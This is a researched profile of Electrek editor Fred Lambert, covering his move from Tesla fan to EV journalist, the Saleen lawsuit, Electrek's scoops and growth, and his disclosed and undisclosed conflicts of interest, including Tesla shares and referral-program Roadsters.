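# Fred Lambert, editor-in-chief of Electrek: career, Tesla reporting and financial disclosures

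## How a Tesla enthusiast became an electric vehicle journalist

Fred Lambert is a journalist from Québec and the editor-in-chief of Electrek, a news and commentary site on electric transport and clean energy. He has covered the electric carmaker Tesla since 2015, and The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post have both used his reporting, according to his Electrek author page. When he started, he had no training in journalism and was a Tesla shareholder who spent his evenings defending the company online. Readers and rival reporters have disputed how much that background influences his writing.

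Electrek belongs to the 9to5 network, a group of technology sites that Seth Weintraub owns and publishes. Weintraub started the first site, a blog about Apple, from a Paris apartment in 2007, according to 9to5Mac's history of the network.

Lambert often writes about two Tesla products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Autopilot is a basic driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed under certain conditions while the driver stays attentive. FSD is more advanced driving software, but despite its name, a driver still has to supervise it in customers' cars.

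### From the subreddit to Electrek

Lambert described his early years in *Electrek Editor Fred Lambert Is a Driving Force in Electric Transportation*, a friendly profile that Inverse published in mid-2019. He traced his interest in electric cars to *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, Chris Paine's 2006 documentary about the EV1, which General Motors began building in 1996, leased to a few drivers and later crushed. The film convinced him that electric cars should be the norm and that "some forces" had made sure they were not. He finished high school in 2008, studied business for a year at Édouard-Montpetit College and dropped out, then worked in sales for Portes Milette, a door manufacturer.

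In 2010 Lambert got involved in the Tesla Motors subreddit, a forum on Reddit. He wrote long posts on the state of the industry and corrected articles from CNBC, The Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times that he thought got the facts about electric cars wrong. He posted as FredTesla and later became a volunteer moderator of the forum.

In *The Truth Behind Electrek's Shady Alliance with Tesla*, a profile for the car site The Drive, Niedermeyer (2018) found that Lambert had also posted bullish recommendations of Tesla stock on The Motley Fool and InvestorsHub, two websites for private investors, and on his own blog, Black Sheep Planet. Lambert had another site, Zalkon, which he presented as a "Capital and Research" business with himself as chief executive. The profile is hostile to Lambert throughout, but it links to the pages it describes on these points.

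Weintraub had come to Tesla as a customer. In BMO Capital Markets' *Inside Stories*, an interview from about 2020, he recalled test-driving a car at a Tesla store in Santa Monica in 2013 because someone else hadn't shown up. He ordered a Model S, Tesla's large sedan, and bought shares in the company while he waited four or five months for the car. When it arrived, he had questions about it but found little worth reading online. He already knew how to run a blog, so he started one. "It was just a hobby at first," he said in Digiday's *Going beyond its Apple roots, 9to5 sees success in new verticals*.

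Weintraub's posts from the autumn of 2013 in Electrek's archive are mostly short items based on press releases and other outlets' stories, with a fan's comments added. When a Model S caught fire near Seattle that October, he wrote that the world was losing its mind over it and reprinted figures from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on how much more often gasoline cars burn. But he also included the firefighters' report that the flames had reignited after they seemed to be under control, and in another post he doubted that seven adults would fit comfortably in Tesla's planned Model X. About two weeks before the fire, he had reported on Musk's tweets about a plan for Autopilot, a subject that would later fill much of the site, and guessed that competition from Google might have prompted the plan.

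Weintraub noticed Lambert's posts on the subreddit and asked him in early 2015 whether he wanted to write for Electrek, which was then getting a few thousand views. Lambert told Inverse that Weintraub disliked how the media covered Tesla and electric cars, a complaint Lambert had had for five years. Niedermeyer dates Lambert's first work for Weintraub's sites to about May 2015. Lambert kept his job and wrote during lunch breaks and at night.

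Lambert was paid under the network's usual arrangement, in which each of Weintraub's writers had their own Google ads on their posts, as Nieman Lab (2014) noted in a summary of a Business Insider story. According to Digiday, these ads provided most of a reporter's income. Writers on these terms earn more when more people read their articles, so someone who covers Tesla has a reason to publish often and to publish what Tesla's followers like to click on, though these incentives may not affect any given story. Lambert said he had not even been thinking about money when the offer came.

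By August 2015 the site had passed 100,000 hits a month, and Lambert resigned from the door company. He became Electrek's head writer the same month. He probably received the title of editor-in-chief between mid-2018 and mid-2019. Niedermeyer still called him head writer in June 2018, and Inverse called him editor-in-chief a year later. Electrek has not used the title consistently, and its *About* page lists him as "lead writer".

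### When Electrek began

Published dates for Electrek's founding range from 2012 to 2016. The domain record for electrek.co goes back to September 2012, and Niedermeyer also dates the founding to that year. Electrek's About page and 9to5Mac's history give 2013, Weintraub's biography at Electrek gives 2014, and Digiday gives 2016.

Electrek was publishing by mid-August 2013, so the two later dates are wrong. In its post *Elon Musk details the Hyperloop transport system*, Weintraub reacted to Musk's newly released design for a high-speed link between Los Angeles and San Francisco ("Sign me up"). Musk released the design on August 12, 2013, and Chang (2013) reported it the same day in *Elon Musk Reveals Design for High-Speed Transit System Hyperloop*. The 2012 date is harder to rule out, but people often register a web address well before they use it, and Weintraub has always tied the blog to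 the car he bought in 2013. Most likely, the address dates from 2012 and the publication from 2013.

Lambert did not help create the Electrek site in 2013, though his author page describes him as "one of the founding members of Electrek". That description can be accurate if it refers to the news operation rather than the website. For its first year and a half, Electrek was a sideline for a publisher with other sites to run, and Inverse dates its beginning "in earnest" to early 2015. Lambert estimated on LinkedIn, in a passage that Niedermeyer reproduced, that he had produced about 95% of the content in his first year. Nobody seems to dispute that he did most of the writing. Weintraub told BMO Capital Markets that he wrote for himself and his Twitter followers at first, and that "a couple of years in" he took on more writers, Lambert in particular.

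### The Saleen dispute

While Lambert was moving into journalism, Saleen Automotive took him to court over things he had written as an amateur. The California firm, which modified Ford Mustangs and other American cars, showed its modified Model S, the Foursixteen, at Pebble Beach in August 2014, as announced in *The All-Electric, All-Performance Saleen FOURSIXTEEN* (2014). A week later, Lambert published a post on Zalkon whose title asked whether Saleen was lying to sell the car. He argued that the company had overstated both its standing with Tesla and the performance it could add, and that its changes would void Tesla's warranty. He then reposted it to the subreddit. In November, Saleen said in *Saleen Expands Electric Performance Vehicle Lineup* (2014) that deliveries had begun.

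Lambert went further on InvestorsHub and Reddit, where he called Saleen's stock a scam. He alleged a pump-and-dump, in which shareholders talk up a stock to sell their own shares at a higher price. He also alleged "something closely resembling a Ponzi scheme", by which he meant that Saleen spent customers' deposits on running costs and needed new deposits to build the cars it already owed. He wrote that he had taken his findings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator.

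On July 20, 2015, Saleen Automotive and its founder, Steve Saleen, asked the Superior Court of Québec for an injunction against Lambert. Jalopnik's *Saleen Is Suing A Guy On Reddit For Calling Them A Scam* reported both sides while the case was open. The company alleged that Lambert had made more than 1,000 comments on InvestorsHub, some under aliases he used to vouch for his own articles, and that his defamatory claims had caused its share price to fall from a high of $0.95 to less than a cent. It denied the scheme he described and that the SEC was investigating it. Steve Saleen said the suit had "nothing to do with Tesla" or with opinions about the company's products.

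Lambert stood by the comparison with a Ponzi scheme. He blamed the fall in Saleen's share price on convertible notes that had started to mature that April. These were loans that the lenders could turn into new shares at a discount of 38 to 40%. He had earlier written that he had "no financial interest" in the stock, according to Motherboard's *A Redditor Is Being Sued by a Car Company for Comments*.

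His figures for customer deposits ($1.7 million) and cash ($21,000) match Saleen Automotive's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for the year to March 2015. In it, the company listed $1,702,656 of customer deposits among the funds it had used to operate, put its cash in early July at about $21,000 and acknowledged substantial doubt that it could stay in business. A company in that position may well fail to deliver cars that people have paid for without its managers having set out to defraud anyone, and nothing in the report shows that they did.

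No court ruled on the allegations, because the two sides settled nine days after the filing. By the company's account, which Jalopnik's *Saleen Settles Lawsuit With Redditor Who Called Them A Scam* printed in full, Lambert accepted an order against further defamatory comments and agreed to withdraw the earlier ones. The other terms stayed private. Lambert closed his online fundraiser for legal costs and told donors that he could not comment further. The SEC (2017) later revoked the registration of Saleen's securities because the company had stopped filing periodic reports, but it made no finding of fraud.

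### Advocate and journalist

A journalist can support a cause but, unlike an advocate, is expected to report the facts that hurt it, to ask the target of an accusation for a response before publishing, and to word the accusation no more strongly than the evidence allows. By that standard, Lambert's posts about Saleen were advocacy, although they contained a good deal of reporting and quoted the filings correctly. The filings didn't support his word "scam", and he was partly concerned for Tesla. In a comment under his own Reddit post, which Niedermeyer quotes, he worried that Saleen's customers would expect Tesla to honor its warranty on modified cars and that "Tesla might experience a backlash" when the cars broke down.

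Lambert, who had posted more than 1,000 comments about one small company, aimed for five stories a day at Electrek and worked 12-hour days. He continued to consult documents and remained convinced that the established press got electric cars wrong. "I was an evangelist way before that," he told Inverse of the period before Electrek.

Lambert thinks an evangelist can report the news, because "everyone has a bias" and readers are better off knowing what it is. Most Electrek articles therefore end with a section called Electrek's Take. The facts are supposed to come first, as free of opinion as he can make them, and his own view goes in the Take, so that readers "know who that guy is that wrote those facts". This is a reasonable defense of opinionated reporting, and many newspapers with a declared political line work in a similar way. It helps less with bias in the choice of stories and facts,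 because readers can't see what was left out. Several Tesla supporters told Niedermeyer, on condition of anonymity, that Electrek blurred the line between journalism and fan media, and one said that Lambert "needs to pick a side".

Other fans told Lambert not to report any bad news about Tesla, arguing that bigger outlets would pick it up and exaggerate it. He said he understood the argument but that his responsibility was to Electrek's readers, who should know "what's going on exactly".

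He wrote about Saleen again in 2022, when the company was once more seeking money from small investors. Like his old posts, Electrek's *Saleen launches shady financing effort and teases modified Tesla vehicles again* relies on the company's own filings, which listed a cash balance of $14,000 and included a clause that took away investors' voting rights. The word "shady" appears in the headline and the first sentence, well before the Take. In the Take, Lambert told readers that Saleen had once sued him "to shut me up" and referred them to a Twitter thread about it, but he did not mention the settlement. A note under the article directs readers to Zalkon, where they can see his portfolio and get monthly ideas for green stocks.

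## How Electrek grew and came to break Tesla news

Almost every figure for Electrek's readership comes from Lambert or the site's publisher. In the LinkedIn passage that Niedermeyer reproduced, Lambert claimed that the site grew from about 20,000 monthly readers to over 1.5 million in his first year. His starting figure for monthly views, about 100,000, matches Inverse's figure for August 2015, so he was probably counting from the month he went full-time. In June 2019 he tweeted that the site had received 10 million unique visitors in a month for the first time. Unique visitor counts usually track devices or browsers rather than people, so someone who reads on a phone and a laptop may be counted twice.

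9to5Mac's *2026 Digital Media Opportunities*, a page written to attract advertisers, lists Electrek at more than 8.8 million unique users a month. That is lower than the June 2019 figure, but Lambert announced that figure as a monthly record, and the network doesn't say which period its number covers.

| Period | Monthly readers | Monthly views | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Lambert's first year | about 20,000 | about 100,000 | Lambert, quoted by Niedermeyer |
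| End of first year | over 1.5 million | 6 million | Lambert, quoted by Niedermeyer |
| Second year | over 2 million | 8 million | Lambert, quoted by Niedermeyer |
| Third year | over 4 million | over 14 million | Lambert, quoted by Niedermeyer |
| June 2019 | 10 million | not given | Lambert, cited by Inverse |
| 2026 | over 8.8 million | over 20 million | 9to5Mac |

Similarweb (2026), a company that estimates web traffic, ranked Electrek 15,316th among the world's websites in March 2026. That put it ahead of three sites that cover similar topics: InsideEVs (25,041st), Teslarati (39,014th) and CleanTechnica (64,390th). General car sites such as Autoblog and Car and Driver ranked higher. The ranking supports the claim that Electrek has a large audience for a specialist site, but it can't confirm the publisher's figure of 8.8 million.

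By his own estimate, Lambert wrote about 95% of Electrek's content in the first year and 90% in the second, and in the third he still wrote the majority while overseeing four other writers. He aimed to write five stories a day, or 1,300 a year on weekdays alone, and he often worked weekends too. By 2019, according to Inverse, a search for information about an electric car normally brought up Electrek before The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal.

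### The scoops

Electrek's reputation also rests on scoops. Lambert's Electrek biography calls him "the first journalist to try Tesla's Autopilot feature back in 2015". The report behind this claim appeared in two parts at the end of September 2015, about two weeks before Tesla released Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, to customers. Selected owners had been testing the software since mid-August.

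In the first part, Electrek's *I rode in a Model S equipped with Tesla's v7 Beta Autopilot*, Lambert said he had flown out for an "unofficial" walk-through. On the highway, the car could steer itself for miles and change lanes when the driver tapped the turn signal. If a faded line or sun glare interfered with the camera, the car alerted the driver to hold the wheel. If the driver ignored the alert for too long, the car gave a second, more urgent one, then flashed its hazard lights, slowed down and steered to the side of the road. Some owners feared the alerts would annoy them, but Lambert thought Tesla had "got it right".

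He was more worried in the second part, Electrek's *Road test*. Tesla meant the system mainly for highways, but drivers could also switch it on in residential streets, which he found "a bit …distressing". He expected "a few problems" if tens of thousands of owners received the same version, and suggested that Tesla might restrict Autosteer by location or set a minimum speed.

Tesla doesn't seem to have arranged the trial. Electrek later said it had published no pictures or video of the system in action "in order to protect our sources", so one of the early testers probably gave Lambert access to a car. He wrote that he "rode in" the car but never said clearly whether he had driven it.

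Other journalists had experienced Autopilot before Lambert. Engadget's *Riding shotgun in Tesla's fastest car ever* (2014) describes a ride at a Tesla event in October 2014, in a Model S that kept to its lane, changed lanes and stopped behind another car without the driver touching the wheel or pedals. Lambert's publisher, Weintraub, described a similar ride in *Former Apple/Segway VP Doug Field gives us a test drive*. But these were short demonstrations on a course laid out for the event, with someone from Tesla in the driver's seat.

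Lambert appears to have been the first journalist to report from a car running the customer software on public roads. Fortune (2015) had tested it on a highway near Tesla's headquarters by October 14. Tesla also let a few journalists try Autosteer in New York traffic before the release, according to CleanTechnica's *What Driving A Tesla Model S With Autosteer Is Like (Videos)* (2015).

Credit for first reporting the Model S redesign is harder to assign. In late 2015, Electrek's *Rumor* repeated a claim from a Tesla owners' forum that a service advisor had mentioned a redesign due around the following spring. Lambert called the claim "unsubstantiated" and said the site didn't normally cover rumors with so little evidence. Tesla denied it at the time, he later wrote, but it proved correct.

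In an early 2016 post for Electrek, Weintraub wrote that he would like the Model S to have a front end closer to the Model X's, and asked why it shouldn't get the same ventilated seats. In April, in Electrek's *Tesla's Model S refresh expected to include Bioweapons grade filter*, he presented both changes as information from sources. By then CNET had published almost the same details, which Engadget's *Upgraded Tesla Model S rumored to arrive next week* (2016) picked up on April 8. Weintraub accepted that CNET's writer had "entirely separate" sources.

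On April 12 Lambert published a reader's picture of the new car in Electrek's *First look at the Tesla Model S with new front-end*. Autoblog (2016) credited Electrek with uncovering it, and Tesla released its own images the same day. Electrek was early with the rumor and first with the picture, though only by hours. CNET was ahead of Electrek in reporting details openly attributed to sources.

Electrek has a stronger claim to breaking the 2020 factory story. On May 15, Electrek's *Tesla's next factory is going to be in Austin, Texas* (2020) reported, citing one unnamed source, that Musk was "set on" the Austin area. Tesla had not yet settled on an exact site. It hoped to be building the Model Y, its small SUV, at the plant by the end of the year, with the Cybertruck pickup to follow by late 2021.

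The Associated Press (AP) reported the same day that Austin and Tulsa, Oklahoma, were finalists, in a story CBS News ran as *Texas Among Finalists For New Tesla Factory*. Bloomberg's *Tesla Will Build Cybertruck Factory in Texas, Report Says* placed the AP report after Electrek's, and The Drive's *The Next Tesla Gigafactory Will Be in Oklahoma or Texas* also named Electrek as the first to report that Tesla had chosen Austin.

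Two months later, Tesla still had not officially chosen a site. Cai and Stinson (2020) described Austin and Tulsa as the finalists on July 15, the day after commissioners in Travis County, Texas, approved a tax rebate worth at least $13.9 million. Tesla confirmed the Texas site on its earnings call a week later (Ruffo, 2020).

Lambert named the right city about two months early, although nobody outside Tesla can tell whether Musk had made a final decision by May. The schedule was badly wrong, since Tesla didn't start delivering Texas-built Model Ys until April 2022.

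Scoops like these led to a dispute over credit. Niedermeyer wrote that Lambert attacked reporters who said they had their own sources for a story he had published, and that other journalists anonymously accused him of using their work without credit. Lambert said he had made enemies by demanding attribution "in no uncertain terms", and blamed the accusations on professional jealousy. He updated the Austin article to say that three outlets had "coincidentally" reported on the factory after he did, but the AP story included a detail he had not mentioned, a visit by Tesla officials to two sites in Tulsa.

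### The access argument

Niedermeyer's 2018 profile presents Electrek's growth as an extreme case of access journalism, which is reporting that depends on the goodwill of the people it covers. A company can give early information and interviews to the reporters it likes and ignore the others, so a reporter who relies on that access has a reason not to offend the company.

The argument is that Electrek's favorable coverage of Tesla and its access to the company reinforced each other. Electrek covered Tesla favorably, defended it against critics and promoted the prospects of its stock. In return it got leaks from inside Tesla and replies and retweets from Musk, who then had 22 million Twitter followers. The leaks and retweets brought in readers, and Lambert could reach more through the Tesla subreddit he moderated. Many of these readers were committed fans or investors who liked favorable coverage,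 which gave Electrek a reason to produce more of it.

Outlets that depend on access usually risk losing readers' trust if readers notice, but Niedermeyer thinks Electrek had little to fear because, for many Tesla fans, "serving Tesla is serving them". He used sources in the Tesla fan community. He attributed the idea of an exchange of favors to the site's critics, including investors betting against Tesla's stock. Lambert and Weintraub declined to speak on the record.

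Lambert told Inverse that Musk had followed Electrek since its early days and helped it by sharing links. The evidence that Tesla itself supplied the leaks is much weaker, at least for the three scoops above. Lambert had to protect whoever showed him Autopilot, and the redesign story began with a forum post that Tesla denied. The Austin leak could have hurt Tesla, since companies often use competition between locations to negotiate better terms.

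An unnamed source may still have had Tesla's approval. More likely, employees and owners took their information to Electrek because they read it and expected it to cover Tesla favorably. Its favorable coverage would then have attracted tips without any arrangement with Tesla.

According to Niedermeyer, Lambert and Weintraub believed they had simply made a smart early bet on Tesla and electric cars. The timing fits, since Lambert's first full-time year included the Model X launch, the release of Autosteer and the unveiling of the Model 3, Tesla's first mass-market car. The number of articles must also have helped, because each one gave search engines another page to find. Niedermeyer objected that InsideEVs covered similar ground and grew far less over the same period. That is evidence against timing as the whole explanation, but he didn't compare how many Tesla stories the two sites published,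 so volume could still account for the gap.

Electrek's traffic records would help separate the two explanations. They would show how many readers came from Twitter and Reddit rather than search engines, and whether the stories Musk shared drew many more readers than similar ones he ignored. Article counts for Electrek and InsideEVs would show how much of the difference could come from the number of articles each site published.

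Electrek kept drawing readers and breaking Tesla news after Musk's goodwill faded. It had its record month in June 2019, two months after Musk called Lambert "de facto anti-Tesla", and it published the Austin story the next year. This suggests that Electrek could keep its audience without his favor, though it is weaker evidence about the first years, when a little-known site had more to gain from a retweet. Musk's attention probably sped up the early growth, but Lambert's output probably did more to sustain it.

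### Where the Take begins

Lambert responds to complaints about favoritism by saying he saves his opinions for Electrek's Take, but some of them also appear in the news report.

A recent example is *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). It covers a petition to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, alleging that cars in Tesla's Robotaxi ride-hailing service speed through active school zones. The cars use Tesla's self-driving software. NHTSA had opened a file to decide whether to investigate, and had until about January 21, 2027, to grant or deny the request.

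The headline carefully uses "weighs" and "claims" to show that nobody has established anything yet. Lambert also told readers early on that the evidence was "small": three social media videos and four incidents counted by NHTSA, with no crashes, injuries or deaths. The prominence he gave these facts suggests that he wasn't only trying to damage Tesla.

But the news report also contains interpretation. Lambert wrote that federal regulators had now turned to Tesla's driverless cars three times in roughly five weeks. He was counting the petition along with an audit query and an order about how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi. Grouping them this way makes a thin complaint look like part of a pattern. He also added "(yet)" to a subheading saying the petition was not an investigation.

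He went further when he discussed the size of the fleet. NHTSA estimated it at about 1,000 vehicles, whereas volunteers tracking the cars had counted only a few dozen active ones in June. Lambert guessed that the agency might be using the number of vehicles Tesla had certified with the Texas motor vehicle department. He then stated flatly, with no source beside the claim, that "those are not all active in the fleet". Both may be right, but under his own rule the guess belongs in the Take.

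Other articles cross the line between news and opinion more clearly. The Austin headline repeated the source's claim that the factory was "going to happen quickly", but Lambert wrote only in the Take that the timeline "just sounds crazy". In a later Electrek article on changes to the Model S and Model X, the news report described changes to the fastest Model S as "nothing significant", and the Take called the whole update "very mild".

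Lambert first had to decide whether to cover the petition. NHTSA has to answer defect petitions whether or not they have merit, so another editor could reasonably have waited for its decision. Lambert could just as reasonably argue that driverless cars near schools deserve early attention. To learn whether he applies the same standard to Tesla's competitors, a reader would have to compare how Electrek handles similar petitions against them.

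## What Lambert held in Tesla and how it was disclosed

While covering Tesla, Lambert owned its shares, drove its cars and earned rewards when other people bought Teslas. Each is a conflict of interest because it could influence his reporting, whether or not it did. Disclosing such interests lets readers take them into account.

In its voluntary code of ethics, the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, asks reporters to avoid real or perceived conflicts of interest and to disclose any they can't avoid. It also tells them to refuse gifts and fees that could compromise their impartiality.

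The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, deals with advertising rather than journalism. Under its endorsement guides, people who recommend a product must disclose any connection to the seller that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the recommendation. The disclosure must be hard to miss. The FTC doesn't think a general notice on a home page is enough, because many people go straight to an individual article. The guides wouldn't normally cover a news story about a delayed car, but they are relevant to an article that praises a Tesla and is followed by a referral code that earns its author a prize.

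### Shares

Lambert gave his fullest account of his shares in September 2024, in the Electrek article *I sold all my Tesla shares (TSLA), here’s why*. He wrote that he had followed Tesla since 2008, invested after it went public in 2010 and had now sold all his shares. His reasons included Tesla's turn toward AI and robots and his distrust of Musk.

Earlier statements about Lambert's and Weintraub's shares are hard to reconcile. Two appeared in The Drive within four months of each other, one in Niedermeyer's profile and the other in a report by Cheromcha (2018), *Electrek’s Editor-in-Chief, Publisher Both Scoring $250,000 Tesla Roadsters for Free*.

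| Date | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Lambert and Weintraub both say they no longer own Tesla stock | Niedermeyer |
| October 2018 | Weintraub and several unnamed Electrek writers own Tesla stock | Cheromcha |
| Mid-2019 | Lambert says he has been a shareholder for "a long time" | Inverse |
| September 2024 | Lambert says he invested after the 2010 flotation and has now sold all his shares | Electrek |

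Lambert's statements can all be true if he sold his shares before June 2018 and bought more within about a year. Niedermeyer described the two men's ownership as "intermittent", which supports this reading. The June 2018 statement is inconsistent with Lambert owning shares continuously from 2010 to 2024. He never explicitly claimed that he had, but most readers of the 2024 article would probably assume it because he mentioned no gap. He also didn't say how many shares he had owned or what he sold them for, so outsiders can't tell how much a rise in Tesla's stock was worth to him.

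Weintraub must have bought shares again between June and October 2018, unless one of The Drive's two reports was wrong.

The shares mattered because Electrek wrote about Tesla's stock as well as its cars. Niedermeyer noted that Lambert regularly covered rises in the share price and that the site once had a Tesla stock ticker on its front page. He also found that Weintraub published two stories about Tesla stock on November 5, 2013, but added "long Tesla", meaning that he owned shares, to only one.

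Lambert still has an interest in the wider industry through Zalkon. The author note under his articles refers readers there for his portfolio and stock ideas. He therefore suggests investments in the industry he reports on, and his articles could affect the price of investments he owns or has recommended.

### Cars

Lambert bought a 2012 Model S secondhand in 2017 and a Model 3 Performance, the fastest Model 3, in 2018. He still had both in mid-2019, when he cited them to Inverse as evidence that he wasn't anti-Tesla. In the 2024 article about his shares, he wrote of having "had Tesla FSD for years", so he presumably still had a Tesla then.

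It is less clear whether he has one now. Weintraub's author note, which appears under his posts, such as *The war on Tesla's sales methods*, lists a Tesla Model 3 and a Model X among his cars. Lambert's note lists no cars.

The cars seem the least troubling of Lambert's three interests in Tesla. A car reporter has good reason to drive the cars he covers, and he bought these himself. An owner may want his car to hold its resale value, and one who has paid for FSD has a reason to hope Tesla finishes it. But Lambert also used his own experience with FSD to tell readers that it was "nothing close to" a system that could drive unsupervised. Financially, buying a Tesla mattered mainly because it let him join the company's referral program.

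### Rewards for sales

Tesla gave owners a personal referral code to share. A buyer who used one got a benefit, such as a discount of up to $1,000 or free charging at Tesla's stations. For the first few sales, the code's owner got prizes such as wheels, toy cars and invitations to company events. An owner with more referrals could earn a Powerwall, Tesla's home battery.

In July 2017 Tesla added a "secret level" that gave owners with at least five referrals a discount on its next-generation Roadster, a sports car it had not yet shown. The discount applied to the Founders Series, an early edition priced at $250,000. Each referral took off 2%, or $5,000, so 50 referrals covered the full price.

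Accounts differ on whether an owner's first five referrals counted toward a free Roadster. Electrek's *Tesla Next Gen Roadster 10% discount appears in referral program*, written when the prize appeared, reported that the first five earned a 10% discount and 50 earned a free car. Electrek's later *Tesla is giving away over 80 new Roadsters for free* reported that the first five only unlocked the level, so an owner needed 55 buyers for one car and 105 for two. The Australian site carsales also reported that YouTuber Ben Sullins won his free Roadster with 55 buyers. At 55, the reward works out at about $4,550 per buyer.

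Cheromcha reported in October 2018 that Lambert had 69 referrals, enough for a free car on either count, and that Weintraub had just passed 50. By January 2019, Lambert had written that he qualified for two free cars. If both figures are right, at least 36 more people used his code in a little over three months.

Lambert estimated that he had brought Tesla about $15 million in sales over the life of the program. That would average about $143,000 a car for 105 buyers, near the top of Tesla's price range at the time, so either he had referred many more people or his estimate was too high. Two Founders Series Roadsters would be worth $500,000 at list price, or about 3% of the sales he claimed, similar to a modest sales commission.

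Lambert also earned smaller referral prizes. In October 2017, The Truth About Cars' *Electrek Loonyland* reported that an eighth referral had earned him a second Powerwall, which it valued at $7,200, and put his potential total at around $30,000. The following year, he and Weintraub said Tesla had not yet delivered much of what it owed them, including several Powerwalls or $3,000 to $3,500 in cash for each. They had given some of the wheels and toy cars to readers.

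Tesla closed the program on February 2, 2019, after Musk said it was adding too much to the cost of the cars. Its replacement offered 1,000 miles of free charging for a referral (Reisinger, 2019, *Tesla Reboots Customer Referral Program With Less Impressive Perks*).

### The undelivered Roadsters

Tesla had promised to start building the Roadster in 2020. Around the end of that year, it gave referral winners about a month to claim their discounts, according to Electrek's *Tesla gives deadline to Roadster referral discount winners*. Tesla's *Previous Referral Program* page now states that all winners have claimed their discounts, which should include Lambert. It also states that Tesla lowered the referral counts of owners it believed had paid for advertising, without naming them. A link under one's own articles is not obviously a paid advertisement, and Lambert continued to count both cars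 as his. In February 2024, Fortune quoted him as "someone who won two of them in the referral program".

He has not received either, because Tesla has not delivered a Roadster to anyone. *Tesla is unveiling the new Roadster for real this time, promise* (Lambert, 2026) lists the delays, the latest of which moved production to 2027 or 2028. Tesla showed a redesigned car on October 15, 2026, but announced no price or production date, according to *Tesla unveils Cyberfied new Roadster that can kickflip* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla 'Cannot Guarantee' Roadster Reservation Holders Will Ever Get a Car* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that people who pay to reserve one must sign a document in which Tesla says it can't guarantee when, or whether, they will get it. The winners' terms may be different, but their prize also depends on Tesla building the car.

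Unless he has since given up his claim, Lambert has up to $500,000 at stake in the Roadster, which Tesla may never build. This gives him a reason to want Tesla to stay in business and finish the car. It could also make his coverage harsher, since he has waited years for something he thinks he earned. Readers can use this information as much in a critical story as in a friendly one.

### The argument over referral codes

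The Truth About Cars, a site that often criticizes the car industry and its press, published its first article on Lambert's rewards in late September 2017. Automotive News, a trade newspaper, followed on October 4 with a story headlined "Electrek faces criticism for giving readers Tesla discount codes". Jalopnik's *This Week In Auto Writer Twitter Fights* includes both headlines. It also includes Lambert's complaint that he had told the reporter the matter wasn't worth commenting on but had sent her a statement anyway.

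Critics objected that Tesla rewarded Lambert for sales while he reported on the company and its competitors. Lambert didn't dispute this, but said he took part in the referral program as a private owner and had no arrangement to promote Tesla. That is a fair answer to suspicions of a secret deal, but the criticism didn't depend on one. Tesla offered the same terms to all owners, few of whom could show a referral code to millions of readers. According to Cheromcha, Lambert's code was at the bottom of every story he published.

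The critics also thought readers didn't know enough to take the reward into account. Jack Baruth, writing in The Truth About Cars, compared people shopping for an electric car to his own readers trying to judge sailboats or a medical treatment. He thought the shoppers could easily take Lambert for an impartial expert and buy through his code.

Lambert replied that he didn't "try to hide" his participation, and the codes were in plain view. Readers who saw one could tell that the writer got something for a sale, but they were unlikely to guess that it could be a $250,000 car. Cheromcha found that Lambert had disclosed his free Roadster at the end of a story that most people would have opened for new pictures of the car.

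In *No Fixed Abode* at The Truth About Cars, Baruth objected mainly to "double dipping". He believed that the separation between car journalism and promotion was breaking down, and complained that other outlets had used his articles to attack Tesla instead.

Lambert answered that journalists who criticized him had referral links in their own work. Many news sites do carry affiliate links, which pay the publisher when a reader buys something. Niedermeyer objected that an outlet's advertising department places those links, whereas Lambert collected the Tesla rewards himself. This distinction is less clear at the 9to5 network, where writers were paid from the ads on their own posts. But those ads brought in money regardless of which carmaker an article favored, while Lambert's code rewarded him only if the reader chose a Tesla.

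He and Weintraub also said they used codes to sell other cars, including the Chevrolet Bolt. This makes it harder to accuse them of working for Tesla alone, but it means they had the same conflict of interest with another carmaker they covered.

They also lost the defense that neither had earned a free Roadster, which was still true in mid-2018. When Cheromcha asked them in October how they reconciled the prize with objective coverage, Weintraub replied, "Nothing has changed."

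Some critics went further and argued that the rewards had changed what Lambert wrote. He had written that there was "certainly an argument" for not requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while using Autopilot. In a June 2018 article for The Drive, *The Dangerous Difference Between Electrek, Journalism, and Truth*, Alex Roy hinted that Lambert's conflicts of interest explained why he was reluctant to criticize Tesla on this point. Roy had no direct evidence. Lambert had been defending Tesla for years before it offered anyone a Roadster, so he may well have written the same thing without a referral code.

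The case against accepting the rewards is stronger because it doesn't require proof that they affected a story. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' ethics code, disclosure alone is enough only for unavoidable conflicts, and Lambert could have avoided this one by leaving his referral code out of his articles.

### What readers were told

In an April 2026 copy of its About page, Electrek says that "some writers" own shares in Tesla, four other named companies and other green energy companies, but it doesn't name the writers. Lambert had sold his Tesla shares by then, though readers couldn't tell from the page whether he was one of those writers. The page also has a notice about affiliate links, but nothing about the writers' cars or the Roadsters that Tesla owes Lambert and Weintraub.

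The author note is more specific. It says that Lambert has a portfolio and where to find it, but it doesn't name any of his holdings, so someone reading about a battery company would have to visit Zalkon to check whether he has money in it. The same wording appears under articles written years apart. Electrek probably adds the current version of the note to old pages, so finding it under a 2019 story doesn't prove that readers saw it in 2019.

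Lambert's stake is most direct in his stories about the Roadster, and he has been inconsistent about mentioning it. In a January 2019 Electrek story on the end of the Roadster reward, he reported that more than 60 people had qualified for one free car and more than 20 of them for a second. His disclosure, "I am one of those people by the way", was clear but appeared only in the Take, so readers who stopped at the end of the news report would have missed it. He went on to give his $15 million estimate and to argue that the cars weren't entirely free, because Tesla got a lot of promotion in return.

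He was franker in about 2023, in Electrek's *Why Tesla should deliver its new Roadster electric supercar*. He argued that delivering the car would bring Tesla cheap publicity and make people trust a new referral program. In the Take, he raised the objection that he was only saying so because he had "earned two Roadsters". He admitted that he was looking forward to getting them but thought his reasoning held up anyway. Readers therefore knew what he stood to gain, though again only after reading the argument.

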